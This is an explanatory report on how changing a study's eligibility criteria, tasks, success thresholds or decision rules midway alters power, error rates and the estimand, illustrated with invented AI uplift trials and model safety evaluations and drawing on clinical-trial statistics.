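# Changing a study's protocol, eligibility criteria or success threshold after it has begun

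## What a success threshold is and what can change during a study

Before running a study to answer a specific question, researchers usually write a protocol that states who may take part, what they will measure and which result will count as a success. The success threshold is the value that result must reach. Researchers sometimes change these plans during the study. They may widen the eligibility criteria when recruitment is slow, replace a broken task, or revise the threshold itself. Clinical trialists have dealt with such changes for decades, and psychologists for less time. AI developers now face them when they test whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards.

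This report uses an invented example throughout. A company wants to know whether its new model helps novices with laboratory biology, so it plans an uplift trial, a randomized trial that compares people working with an AI system and people working without it. The team will recruit 300 adults who have studied no biology since school and randomly assign them to two groups, or arms, of 150. One arm can use the model and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same harmless five-step procedure, and anyone who completes at least four steps passes. Under the protocol, the team will report uplift if the model arm has the higher pass rate with a p-value below 0.05. The company will add safeguards if that pass rate is also at least 15 percentage points higher. After 150 participants, the staff notice that fewer people are passing than expected. They change the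 entry rule to admit people with a year of university biology, recruit the other 150, and announce a verdict based on all 300.

### The statistical vocabulary

The null hypothesis of this trial is that the model makes no difference to the pass rate. Suppose 30 of 150 people pass without the model and 48 of 150 pass with it, a gain of 12 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that wide if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. Here it is about 0.018, which does not mean that the model has a 1.8% chance of making no difference to the pass rate.

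Changes made during a study can violate the assumptions behind a p-value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that these include assumptions about conduct, for example that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A small p-value may come from a real effect or from a breach of the protocol, and a reader cannot tell which from the p-value alone. Greenland and colleagues also distinguish the p-value, which is calculated from the data, from the 0.05 cut-off, which is part of the design and should stay the same whatever the data look like.

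The false positive rate is the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. If the plan is followed and the cut-off is 0.05, about 5 in 100 trials of a useless model will show a significant difference in one direction or the other. Power is the probability of declaring an effect when an effect of a stated size exists. If the model truly raises the pass rate from 20% to 35%, a trial of 300 people will give a p-value below 0.05 about 83% of the time. The company's rule for safeguards is harder to meet because it also requires an estimated gain of at least 15 points. If the true gain is exactly 15 points, the estimate will fall below that about half the time, so the power of the complete rule is closer to 50%.

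A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. For a gain of 12 points, it runs from about 2 to about 22. The 95% means that over many valid trials, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug regulators, describes its parts as the treatments being compared, the population, the variable recorded for each person, and the summary that compares the groups. In the invented trial, the treatments are the model plus internet and internet alone, the population is adults who haven't studied biology since school, the variable is whether each person passes the procedure, and the summary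 is the difference in pass rates. Investigators must also decide how to treat events during the trial that complicate the measurement, such as a member of the internet-only arm consulting a commercial chatbot at home, a risk noted in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations. If they count that person's result anyway, they estimate the effect of offering the model, which may differ from the effect of using it.

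The new entry rule changed the effect the study estimates. If complete novices gain 5 points from the model and people with a year of university biology gain 25, an even mixture of the two gains 15 on average. That meets the company's threshold, even though the novices it set out to study gained only 5.

Pre-registration records a study's plan in a dated, unalterable form before anyone has seen the data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three features: researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post them where others can find them before observing the outcomes, and then report every analysis they planned. The statistical analysis plan is the detailed part, naming the test, the exclusions and the treatment of missing data. If the plan is vague, researchers can make choices later that nobody will recognise as changes. Willroth and Atherton (2024),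 in *Best Laid Plans*, give the example of a plan to use parents' education that never says how to combine the mother's level with the father's. They call such gaps unregistered steps and distinguish them from deviations, which are differences between what the researchers registered and what they did.

### Three kinds of threshold

People speak of "the threshold" of a study when the protocol may hold several. The invented trial has three:

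- The statistical threshold, a p-value below 0.05, governs how surprising the data must be under the null hypothesis.
- The substantive threshold, a gain of at least 15 points, governs how large an effect must be before the company acts.
- The pass mark, four steps out of five, governs what counts as success for a single participant. In a test of a model alone, the equivalent is the mark for a single task.

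The 12-point gain met the statistical threshold but not the substantive one. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) note in the American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that the belief that a significant result must be large or meaningful persists even among people with advanced statistical training.

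A protocol's wording can separate the statistical part of a success threshold from the tolerance chosen for the study. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, requires a 95% upper confidence bound on a false-admission rate to be at most 0.20. The 95% is the statistical part, and the 0.20 is a tolerance chosen for that one experiment. The paper warns against reading the 0.20 as a false-alarm rate or a universal standard.

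The success threshold gets too little attention, and some researchers would rather not use one for the main result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage of a procedure, because a single yes-or-no inference about uplift reveals little about how people use the system. This record is more informative, but it also gives investigators more results to choose from. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, therefore calls for one primary outcome, or one composite with justified weights, fixed before the experiment begins. The two recommendations are compatible if the team names the primary outcome first and treats the other results as descriptive.

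One threshold can change without the others changing. Relaxing the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.10 affects only how easily the trial declares an effect. Lowering 15 points to 10 changes when the company acts. Lowering the pass mark from four steps to three is the least visible of these changes, because the company can still truthfully say it kept its 15-point threshold, even though passing is now easier. The new entry rule changed which people the three thresholds applied to, without altering the thresholds themselves.

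### What changed, when, with what knowledge and why

Researchers can change three parts of a study: the participants, the tasks or measures, and the decision rule. The decision rule is the full procedure for reaching a conclusion from the data, including the outcome, test, threshold and stopping point.

Researchers can change who takes part in a study by changing its eligibility criteria, which matter a lot in uplift research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, set both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for its non-expert participants. The team invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and staff checked each registrant by hand against the criteria. Changing either limit during recruitment would have produced a different sample. Changing the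 eligibility criteria or the task can also alter a study's statistical power, while changing the decision rule can raise the false positive rate.

How much any of this matters depends on when the change was made, what its makers had seen, and why they made it.

Willroth and Atherton distinguish five times when a study's plan can change: before data collection, during it, after it but before anyone has opened the data, after opening the data but before the planned analysis has given a result, and after that result is known. The risk of bias grows with each stage, but a late change is not necessarily harmful. In one of their own studies, they had planned to divide participants' ages by ten but, after they had access to the data, did not. Dividing by ten changes only the units of the result, so the omission could not have affected the direction or statistical significance of any finding.

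Apart from its date, a change can be classified by what the people who made it had seen. It is blinded if they do not know which arm each result came from, even if they have looked at pooled data, and unblinded if they have seen results by arm. SPIRIT, the standard guidance on the content of clinical trial protocols, makes a related distinction: a change of eligibility partway through can complicate analysis and interpretation, and one based on the trial's own data can also introduce bias. The staff in the invented trial had seen only the overall pass rate, so their change was blinded. If they had noticed that the model was not helping complete novices and brought in students for that reason, they would have been steering the trial towards a result.

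Blinding is a matter of degree, however. If everyone expects a pass rate of about 20% without the model, and the pooled rate across two equal arms is 35%, they can infer that the rate in the model arm is near 50%. Blinding is also weaker in uplift trials because participants, and anyone observing them, know whether they have an AI system. A team that calls a change blinded should be able to show who had access to which information.

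Reasons for a change range from a typing error to a wish for a better result. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, lists five situations that can call for a deviation: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, assumptions that fail, and auxiliary hypotheses that prove false. He argues against treating every deviation as a fault. A deviation can lower or raise the severity of a test, meaning its capacity to expose a false claim, and it can make the inference more valid. If one of the five steps in the biology procedure depends on a faulty reagent, keeping that step follows the protocol but produces a result that reflects the reagent instead of the effect being studied. Of the three facts, the reason is the hardest for an outsider to check. Version histories and access logs can establish when a change was made and what was known at the time,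 but outsiders mostly have to rely on the people who made the change to explain why. Even if their reason is sincere, data they had already seen may still have influenced them.

### Why a pilot is different

Much of what went wrong in the invented trial would have been harmless in a pilot a month earlier. *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge et al., 2016) describes a pilot as a future study, or part of one, run on a smaller scale to find out whether and how to proceed. A team that tries its procedure on 20 people and sees almost nobody pass can change the tasks, the entry rule and the pass mark as often as it likes, provided those 20 people stay out of the main analysis. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends piloting on a separate sample, checking for tasks that are too hard or too easy to show a difference, and reporting every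 modification that followed.

When a study is changed after it has begun, the results already collected still count in the final analysis. It then combines people who met one set of conditions with people who met another, and whoever made the change may have known the early results. Some medical trials include an internal pilot, an opening phase whose participants are also counted at the end. Such trials need progression criteria, which set the conditions for continuing and are the subject of *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*. Adaptive designs go further and state in advance which features may change and how the analysis will allow for it. The invented trial had neither an internal pilot nor an adaptive design, and relabelling its first 150 participants as a pilot afterwards would not change that.

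### Safety evaluations and the cost of a missed effect

AI evaluations take several forms. A benchmark scores a model's answers on a fixed set of problems. In human rating studies, people judge the model's outputs for harm or accuracy. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. An uplift trial measures what people can do with the model that they could not do without it.

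In most research, the main error to guard against is reporting an effect that does not exist. A safety evaluation often aims to show that a danger is absent, so missing a real effect may do more harm than a false alarm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that studies of harmful uplift should reverse the usual priorities. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety and planning for at least 95% power to detect it, while keeping the cut-off at 0.05. In the invented trial, detecting a 15-point difference with that power would take about 230 people per arm instead of 150. They measure effects as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give a ratio of 5 as an example of a concerning level. The gain from 20% to 32% is a ratio of 1.6, so whether a result counts as concerning depends heavily on the substantive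 threshold and the scale it uses.

A non-significant result is weak support for a claim of safety. Suppose 30 people had passed without the model and 42 with it. The gain would be 8 points, with a p-value of about 0.10. It would be careless to report that the trial found no uplift, because the confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points and so includes 15, the gain at which the company's own rules trigger safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which allows the team to claim that any effect is negligible only if the data rule out effects outside limits fixed in advance.

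Tests of models alone raise the same issue. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that a suite of 520 prompts has 22.6% power to detect a halving of the harm rate when a model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 3,700 prompts per model. Setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes fewer prompts. If a model answers 520 independent prompts with no harmful replies, a binomial calculation puts its harm rate on prompts of that kind below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The number of prompts a test needs therefore depends on the claim it has to support, and a team that switches from one of these claims to the other midway has changed the estimand.

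People disagree about where to set the statistical threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. In the invented trial, that cut-off would reduce power from 83% to about 54%, so the trial would miss a real gain of 15 points nearly half the time. A larger sample can satisfy both sides, since about 350 people per arm would give 95% power even at 0.005. If the sample cannot grow, the case for the laxer cut-off looks stronger when the conclusion at issue is that a model is safe.

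The reversal also affects which changes deserve suspicion. Reviewers of drug trials look for changes that could manufacture an effect, since the sponsor usually wants one. An AI developer may prefer to find no effect, and it can do this without changing the p-value cutoff, by raising the pass mark until almost nobody in either arm succeeds. That pushes the gap between the arms towards zero, however capable the model is.

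## How changing participants or tasks alters power and the question answered

Admitting weaker participants can shrink the gap between the arms, much as raising the pass mark does. The new participants may gain less from the model, or their results may vary more, and either makes a real effect harder to detect. The trial also starts to measure the effect in a different group of people.

### The sensitivity index

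Chow and Shao (2005), in *Inference for clinical trials with some protocol amendments*, addressed this problem in medical trials, where patients who enrol after an amendment may not match the population the investigators set out to study. Chow and Song (2015), in *On controversial statistical issues in clinical research*, measure the effect with a sensitivity index, which they credit to Chow and Shao and to earlier work by Chow, Shao and Hu.

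Suppose a treatment has an average effect m in the original population, where individual results have a standard deviation s. In the new population the effect is m + e and the standard deviation is C times s. The ratio of effect to noise was m/s and is now (m + e)/(Cs). Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the index:

D = (1 + e/m) / C

In the standard sample-size formula, the required number of participants is proportional to (s/m)², where m is the effect and s is the standard deviation. A change of population therefore multiplies that number by 1/D², where D is the new m/s divided by the old one. If the effect is 10% smaller and the standard deviation 10% larger, D is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the trial needs about 49% more participants. If a trial with 80% power under a two-sided 5% test keeps its original size, its power falls to about 63%.

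Chow and Song tabulate the index, D, for a range of shifts. In one of the worst cases, the effect is 20% smaller and the spread 20% larger, so D is 0.667 and the study needs 2.25 times as many participants to keep the same power. If the effect and the spread are both 20% larger, D is exactly 1 and power is unchanged. An index of 1 is therefore no evidence that the population stayed the same.

The index compares two whole populations, but a trial amended midway includes participants from both. If a fraction w of the participants join after the change, the average effect in the pooled data is m + w × e. The variance within each arm is the weighted average of the two groups' variances plus w(1 − w) times the squared difference between the groups' average scores. This last term appears even when the treatment helps both groups equally. Suppose half the participants join late and score one standard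 deviation lower than the others in both arms, with the same effect and the same spread. The pooled variance rises by 25%, and so does the required sample size. An analysis that compares people only with others from the same period avoids this increase.

Nobody knows e and C in advance. Estimating e during the trial requires comparing the arms, which would unblind the team. The index is therefore most useful before an amendment, when a statistician can try a range of plausible values and see how many more participants each would require.

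### A worked example with pass rates

In a second invented trial, smaller than the first, the team expects 20% of people to pass without AI and 40% with it. With 62 people per arm, the trial has 80% power under a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only a gain. Recruitment is slow, so the team drops a requirement for a school science qualification. Newly eligible people end up as half of each arm, and 5% of them pass without AI and 15% with it.

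| | Original entrants | Newcomers | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate without AI | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Pass rate with AI | 40% | 15% | 27.5% |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Ratio of pass rates | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Power falls from 80% to about 68%, and restoring it would take 85 people per arm. The loss is smaller than it would otherwise be because pass rates vary less as they approach zero. The effect shrinks by a quarter, but the standard deviation also shrinks by about 12%, so the standardized effect size (d) falls to about 85% of its original value.

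Suppose the protocol also sets a threshold for the size of the effect. After the change, the expected gain is 15 points and the expected ratio to the control rate is 2.2, so the trial is expected to miss a threshold of 20 points but pass a threshold of twice the control rate. The chance that the estimate reaches 20 points falls from roughly even to about a quarter, while the chance that it reaches a doubling rises from roughly even to about 60%. A team that had not specified whether the threshold was a difference or a ratio could settle the verdict by choosing one after widening entry.

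Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, show the same thing with real data on blood-pressure treatment and stroke over five years. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in people at moderate risk and in people at low risk, but it prevented 8 strokes per 100 people in the first group and only 0.6 per 100 in the second. Enrolling more low-risk patients would have barely changed the result measured against a threshold set as a ratio, but would have made a threshold set in percentage points very hard to reach.

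Ratios can also change with who takes part, so they are not always the safer choice. In the worked example the ratio rose from 2.0 to 2.2, and it would have reached 3.0 if only newcomers had taken part. *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids*, a review of tools that explain treatment options to patients, found that the relative gain in knowledge depended on how much the control group already knew. Researchers often say that differences in points vary more between studies than ratios do, but Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, note that others have challenged the arguments for this claim. One difficulty is that the usual tests for variation are expected to reject the hypothesis of no variation more often for differences than for odds ratios.

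Colnet and colleagues find that the difference in points is easier to carry over to a new population, because an analyst needs to adjust only for characteristics that alter the treatment's effect. Other measures generally also require adjustment for characteristics that predict the outcome without altering the effect.

The team should choose the scale that suits the decision the trial will inform. If a company wants to know how many more people could complete a dangerous procedure, the difference in percentage points gives that number directly, since a gain of 15 points means 150 more people in every 1,000. Whichever scale the team picks, it should calculate what the threshold would mean in the new population before changing the entry rule.

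### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard for the participants that nearly everyone fails, whatever help they have. A ceiling effect occurs when the task is so easy that nearly everyone passes. In both cases, pass rates can differ only slightly between the arms.

Odds make this easier to see. The odds of passing are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* explains that a treatment can multiply the odds by the same factor at every level of baseline risk, which cannot hold in general for a fixed difference in points or a fixed ratio of probabilities. Going from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 2.67. If AI has that effect on everyone, the results depend heavily on who takes part:

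| Pass rate without AI | Pass rate with AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 91% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 | 1.0 |

A threshold of 20 points is out of reach at both ends of the table. A threshold of twice the control rate becomes impossible to meet once more than half of the control arm passes, since no pass rate can exceed 100%. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, derive a similar curve for medicine from theoretical models, in which patients at moderate risk gain most and those at low or high risk gain least. A constant effect on the odds is an assumption, and the newcomers in the worked example did not follow it exactly, since their odds rose by a factor of about 3.4.

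Making the tasks harder pushes both arms' scores towards the floor, and making them easier pushes scores towards the ceiling. If the study uses a suite of tasks, changing the mix can also change the average gain. Suppose people attempt 100 problems, of which 50 are so easy that the model makes no difference. On the other 50, it raises the pass rate by 30 points, so the average gain is 15 points. If the team removes 25 of the easy problems because they are uninformative, the average gain rises to 20 points, even though the model helps just as much as before on each remaining problem.

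A team that revises a task suite for a model alone can usually run the same model on both versions and report both scores. The same comparison is rarely reliable in an uplift trial, because human participants have learned from the first version by the time they see the second.

### A different question

Fletcher (2015) links entry rules to the estimand by noting that inclusion and exclusion criteria define the population a trial studies. Chow and Chang (2008), in *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials*, call the result of repeated amendments a moving target population. Chow and Corey (2011), in *Benefits, challenges and obstacles of adaptive clinical trial designs*, warn that such a trial may no longer answer its original question.

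The 15-point gain in the worked example is a correct average for the people who took part, but few decisions need that average, because the share of newcomers in it depends on when the team changed the rule and how fast it recruited afterwards. If newcomers had made up 80% of the sample, the expected gain would have been 12 points, and if they had made up 20%, it would have been 18.

If the team recorded who entered under which rule, it can choose better weights. For a difference in points, Colnet and colleagues average the gains across groups, weighting each by that group's share of the population of interest. If the company believes that 90% of the people it worries about resemble the original entrants, the relevant gain is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10, or 19 points. The accuracy of this figure depends on the estimate for each group, and the calculation assumes that people in the trial gain as much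 as similar people outside it. The company should also settle on the 90% before it sees the results by arm, because a higher weight moves the answer closer to 20.

### When the allocation ratio changes too

So far, half of the participants in each period have gone to each arm. Each arm therefore has the same expected share of newcomers, so randomization keeps the arms comparable even when the population changes. If the allocation ratio changes at the same time as the population, the expected shares differ, and randomization no longer keeps the arms comparable across the whole study.

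Suppose the team first assigns 40 people to each arm. After widening eligibility, it assigns 60 newcomers to the AI arm and only 20 to the control arm, to get more data on how people use the model. With the pass rates from the worked example, the control arm has 8 + 1 = 9 passes among 60 people, or 15%. The AI arm has 16 + 9 = 25 passes among 100 people, or 25%. The pooled gap is 10 points, but an equal split of the same people would have given 15. Newcomers pass less often, and they lower the AI arm's average more because they make up 60% of that arm and only a third of the control arm.

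The distortion appears even if the model has no effect and participants in both arms pass at the control rates. The overall pass rate is then 15% in the control arm and 11% in the AI arm, which makes the model look harmful.

Changing the share of visitors who see a new version of a page partway through an online experiment can bias the comparison. *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020), on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, explains that the change ties a visitor's arm to the time of their first visit, which causes bias if that time is also related to the outcome. Garcia's simulations in *Adaptive Randomization Ratios in Multi-arm Clinical Trials* show that changing the randomization ratio while patient characteristics drift can also raise the false positive rate.

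Researchers can fix this by keeping the ratio constant or including time in the analysis. Berry Consultants' *Comments on the draft FDA master protocol guidance* notes that only a constant ratio guarantees comparable groups, and that similar problems arise when patients differ in eligibility. In the example above, comparing people within each period recovers the gains of 20 and 10 points.

### Pooling, stratifying and testing each period separately

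After a change of eligibility, the simplest analysis pools everyone and ignores the date. A stratified analysis calculates the difference between the arms within each period and then averages the two differences. The team can also test each period separately and either report two results or combine the two p-values. For the worked example, with 31 people per arm in each period, normal approximations give these powers under a one-sided 5% test:

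| Analysis | Power | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everyone | 68% | A gain in the mixture that took part |
| Stratify by period, equal weights | 71% | An average gain across the two groups |
| Combine the two p-values by Fisher's method | 68% | A gain in at least one period |
| Test original entrants only | 55% | A gain among original entrants |
| Test newcomers only | 38% | A gain among newcomers |

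Stratifying does slightly better than pooling because it removes the variance due to the difference between the groups' pass rates. It also protects against a change in the allocation ratio. But some standard methods give more weight to the more precise difference, which here is the newcomers' because their pass rates are close to zero. Those weights would lower the expected gain from 15 points to about 13.

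Testing only the original entrants answers the original question, but it uses half the data and has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a 20-point gain. Testing each period separately and declaring success if either result is significant would raise the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 10%.

Pooling groups seems to work best when they respond similarly to treatment. *Implementing Response-Adaptive Randomisation in Stratified Rare-disease Trials* (2024) simulates trials with two strata of 20 patients each. When the treatments worked equally well in both strata, pooling raised power substantially and the false positive rate slightly. Pooling could mislead when the effects differed between strata. In one scenario, each of two treatments had no effect in one of the strata, but the pooled analysis had a 75% probability of finding an effect for both treatments. A clinician relying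 on this result would have given each treatment to a group it could not help.

Chow and Shao instead fit a regression to the average results in each phase, so that data collected after an amendment can inform an estimate for the original population. With a single amendment, each arm supplies only two points. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so the data cannot show whether a line is the right model.

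### The simulations of Lösch and Neuhäuser

Lösch and Neuhäuser (2008), in *The statistical analysis of a clinical trial*, compared pooling with Fisher's combination test for trials whose entry criteria had changed once. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values from the periods before and after the change. If the treatment does nothing in either period, −2 times the natural logarithm of the product follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The combined result is significant at the 5% level when the product is below about 0.0087. P-values of 0.08 and 0.09 would meet this threshold, although neither is significant alone.

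The simulated trials had two arms and a normally distributed outcome. In the first scenario, the amendment came halfway through recruitment, with 50 patients per arm before it and 50 after. In the second, it came a third of the way through, with 25 per arm before and 50 after. The variance after the amendment was 1 to 3 times the variance before it. Each setting had 10,000 simulated trials, or 100,000 for estimating the false positive rate, analysed with one-sided t-tests at the 5% level.

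Both methods held the false positive rate at about 5%. If the investigators also required a significant result in at least one period, the rate fell to about 4.5%. Pooling had slightly more power when the two periods were similar. The combination test caught up when the standard deviation after the amendment was roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the earlier one. The size of the treatment effect also mattered:

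| True effect | Power of the combination test minus power of pooling |
|---|---|
| Small (0.05 to 0.2) | −2.4 to +3.0 percentage points |
| Medium (0.2 to 0.75) | −3.4 to +7.1 percentage points |
| Large (0.8 to 1.0) | −0.1 to +3.1 percentage points |

The combination test had a clearer advantage when average scores in both arms shifted between the periods and the variance also rose. It also did well when the treatment effect fell from 0.5 to 0.2 after the amendment, a drop a team might expect after relaxing its entry rules. Lösch and Neuhäuser recommend the combination test whenever an amendment has changed the entry criteria, and say the amendment should specify it.

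That recommendation goes further than the simulations support. Most of the differences are a few percentage points, and the only comparison is with naive pooling. A shift in average scores weakens the pooled test by inflating the estimated noise, but stratifying by period would also remove that inflation. In the worked example, the stratified analysis had more power than Fisher's test. The paper also covers only hypothesis tests, not effect size, so a team with a 20-point threshold would still need to estimate the effect and decide which population the estimate describes.

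Chow and Chang say that methods of this kind are valid only if the population stays constant across stages, which seems to rule out the use that Lösch and Neuhäuser propose. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different claims. Even when the population changes between periods, the combined p-value remains valid for the claim that the treatment works in at least one of them, but it cannot support a claim about a single population. To identify which period had the effect, Lösch and Neuhäuser allow investigators to claim an effect in any period whose own p-value is at most 0.05, once the combined test is significant.

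They also suggest testing whether the effect differs between periods, but only as exploration. In the worked example, a two-sided 5% test would detect the difference between gains of 20 and 10 points only about 11% of the time, so a non-significant result is a poor reason to pool the two periods.

All of this assumes that nobody used unblinded data when deciding on the amendment. If the team widens the eligibility criteria because the early results by arm look disappointing, the second period's population depends on the first period's p-value, and the simulated error rates no longer apply. The general theory of combination tests covers designs that allow such decisions.

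### What ICH E9 says about inclusion criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration's edition of ICH E9, the drug regulators' guideline on statistical principles, says that inclusion and exclusion criteria should stay constant throughout recruitment, with occasional exceptions. New medical knowledge may justify a change in a long trial, and so may frequent violations of the entry rules or very slow recruitment caused by overly strict criteria. Investigators should make the change without breaking the blind and describe it in a protocol amendment that also covers the statistical consequences, such as a new sample size or an analysis stratified by the old and new criteria.

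The second trial's reason for widening entry would qualify, but its sample size would be hard to revise under blinding. The team expected a pooled pass rate of 30% and would now see about 20%. The two arms could then have pass rates of 10% and 30%, which would require 47 people per arm, or 15% and 25%, which would require 195. A blinded check can show that the population has changed, but not how much larger the trial needs to be. The team has to assume an effect size in the new population and should state that assumption in the amendment.

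If a team tightens its criteria instead, it may want to drop earlier participants who would no longer qualify. ICH E9 permits excluding people who turn out to have violated an existing entry rule without risk of bias only if staff measured the criterion before randomization, can detect violations objectively, examine everyone equally closely and exclude every violation they find. The same conditions make sense for a new rule applied to earlier participants. They could allow a rule based on qualifications recorded at registration, but not one based on how seriously people seemed to take the task.

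The guideline is stricter about trials that aim to show that two treatments are equivalent, because many flaws in design or conduct push the result towards that conclusion. Violations of the entry criteria are among the flaws it says to minimise. Safety evaluations that aim to rule out uplift have the same weakness. Suppose the company in the second trial will call the model safe if a one-sided 95% confidence bound excludes a gain of 20 points. Among the original entrants the true gain is exactly 20, so the trial should wrongly exclude it only about 5% of the time. With newcomers as half the sample, the pooled analysis excludes it about 17% of the time, and although that conclusion is correct for the mixed group, it is wrong for the people the company first set out to study.

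## How changing the decision rule alters error rates

Changing the decision rule alters which results count as a success. Unlike dropping an entry requirement, it does not change what the trial measures. The simplest case is a test of a model alone, where the team compares one score with one pass mark.

### Moving a pass mark

Suppose a developer gives a model 20 independent multiple-choice tasks with four options each, so that guessing solves 25% of them. The protocol treats 9 correct answers as evidence that the model knows something about the subject. A model that only guesses gets at least 9 right with probability 4.1%, which is the test's false positive rate. Lower marks have these consequences:

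| Pass mark out of 20 | Chance that a model solving 25% passes | Chance that a model solving 50% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.1% | 75% |
| 8 | 10.2% | 87% |
| 7 | 21.4% | 94% |

A developer that set the pass mark at 8 from the start would have a more lenient test with a known error rate, and might reasonably accept that in return for the extra power. If the developer instead lowers the mark to 8 after seeing the model score 8, it may still quote a false positive rate of 4.1%, but the actual rate is at least 10.2% because a guessing model that scored 8 would now pass.

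A guessing model's chance of passing could be higher, because it depends on which other scores the developer would have accepted. If the developer would also have accepted a 7, the chance was 21.4%, even though the developer moved the mark by only one task. An outsider can't calculate the true rate, because the developer never had to decide about those other scores.

Now suppose the tasks measure a hazardous skill, and a model that can solve 25% of them needs safeguards. The error to avoid is clearing such a model. If the developer adds safeguards only at a score of 9 or more, it will clear the model 95.9% of the time. Lowering the mark to 7 is more cautious here, because it reduces that rate to 78.6%.

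Neither threshold comes close to ruling out the danger. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model below 5%, the developer could clear the model only if it solved at most 1 task, which a dangerous model would do 2.4% of the time. If the developer were willing to raise the limit to 2 after seeing the model solve 2 tasks, the chance of wrongly clearing it would rise to 9.1%. If the developer were willing to go to 3, it would be 22.5%.

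### Repeated looks at the data

A team can also keep its threshold but apply it more than once. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how repeated testing affects the chance of a significant result, for binomial, normal and exponential data. They wanted to know, among other things, whether the increase becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. It is already noticeable after two. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for two equally good treatments, compared at evenly spaced points with a two-sided 5% test:

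| Number of looks | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The false-positive rate rises because the team stops the study after a significant result but looks again after a non-significant one. The second look adds 3 percentage points instead of nearly 5 because it reuses the data from the first, so the two results tend to agree. With unlimited looks, the team is certain to get a significant result eventually.

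Pocock illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, analysed five times. At the third analysis the response rates were almost equal, at 45% and 47%. By the fifth they were 34% and 53%, a difference with a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a single planned test, but with five analyses the threshold at each must be 0.0158 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Few trials of the period used such a rule. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

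Frequent testing in small samples raises the false-positive rate more. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated a researcher who starts with 10 people in each of two conditions, tests again each time one person is added to each condition, and stops when the result is significant or each condition has 50 people. When there is no effect, this researcher reports a significant effect 22% of the time.

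*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that peeking also increases the chance of detecting a real effect. Stopping a safety evaluation at the first sign of danger therefore errs towards caution, whereas stopping at the first sign of safety makes it easier to miss a real danger. For example, a trial with 80% power at full size has only about 51% power halfway through. If the team looks once at that point and reports no uplift unless the result is already significant, it will miss a real effect about half the time instead of a fifth.

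### Choosing between outcomes and combining choices

If a team measures two outcomes and accepts either as evidence of success, a useless treatment has two chances to look effective. The false positive rate rises from 5% to nearly 10% if the outcomes are independent, just as it does when a team tests two periods separately and accepts either result. The rate rises less if the outcomes are correlated, and stays at 5% if they always agree. A team that hopes to find no effect can instead report whichever outcome shows none. If each of two independent tests has 80% power, at least one will miss a real effect 36% of the time.

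Simmons and colleagues measured how combining several choices of this kind affects the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 samples with no real effect and counted how often at least one permitted analysis gave a p-value below 0.05. The basic design had two conditions with 20 people each.

| What the researcher may do | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
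| Add 10 people per condition if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
| All four combined | 60.7% |

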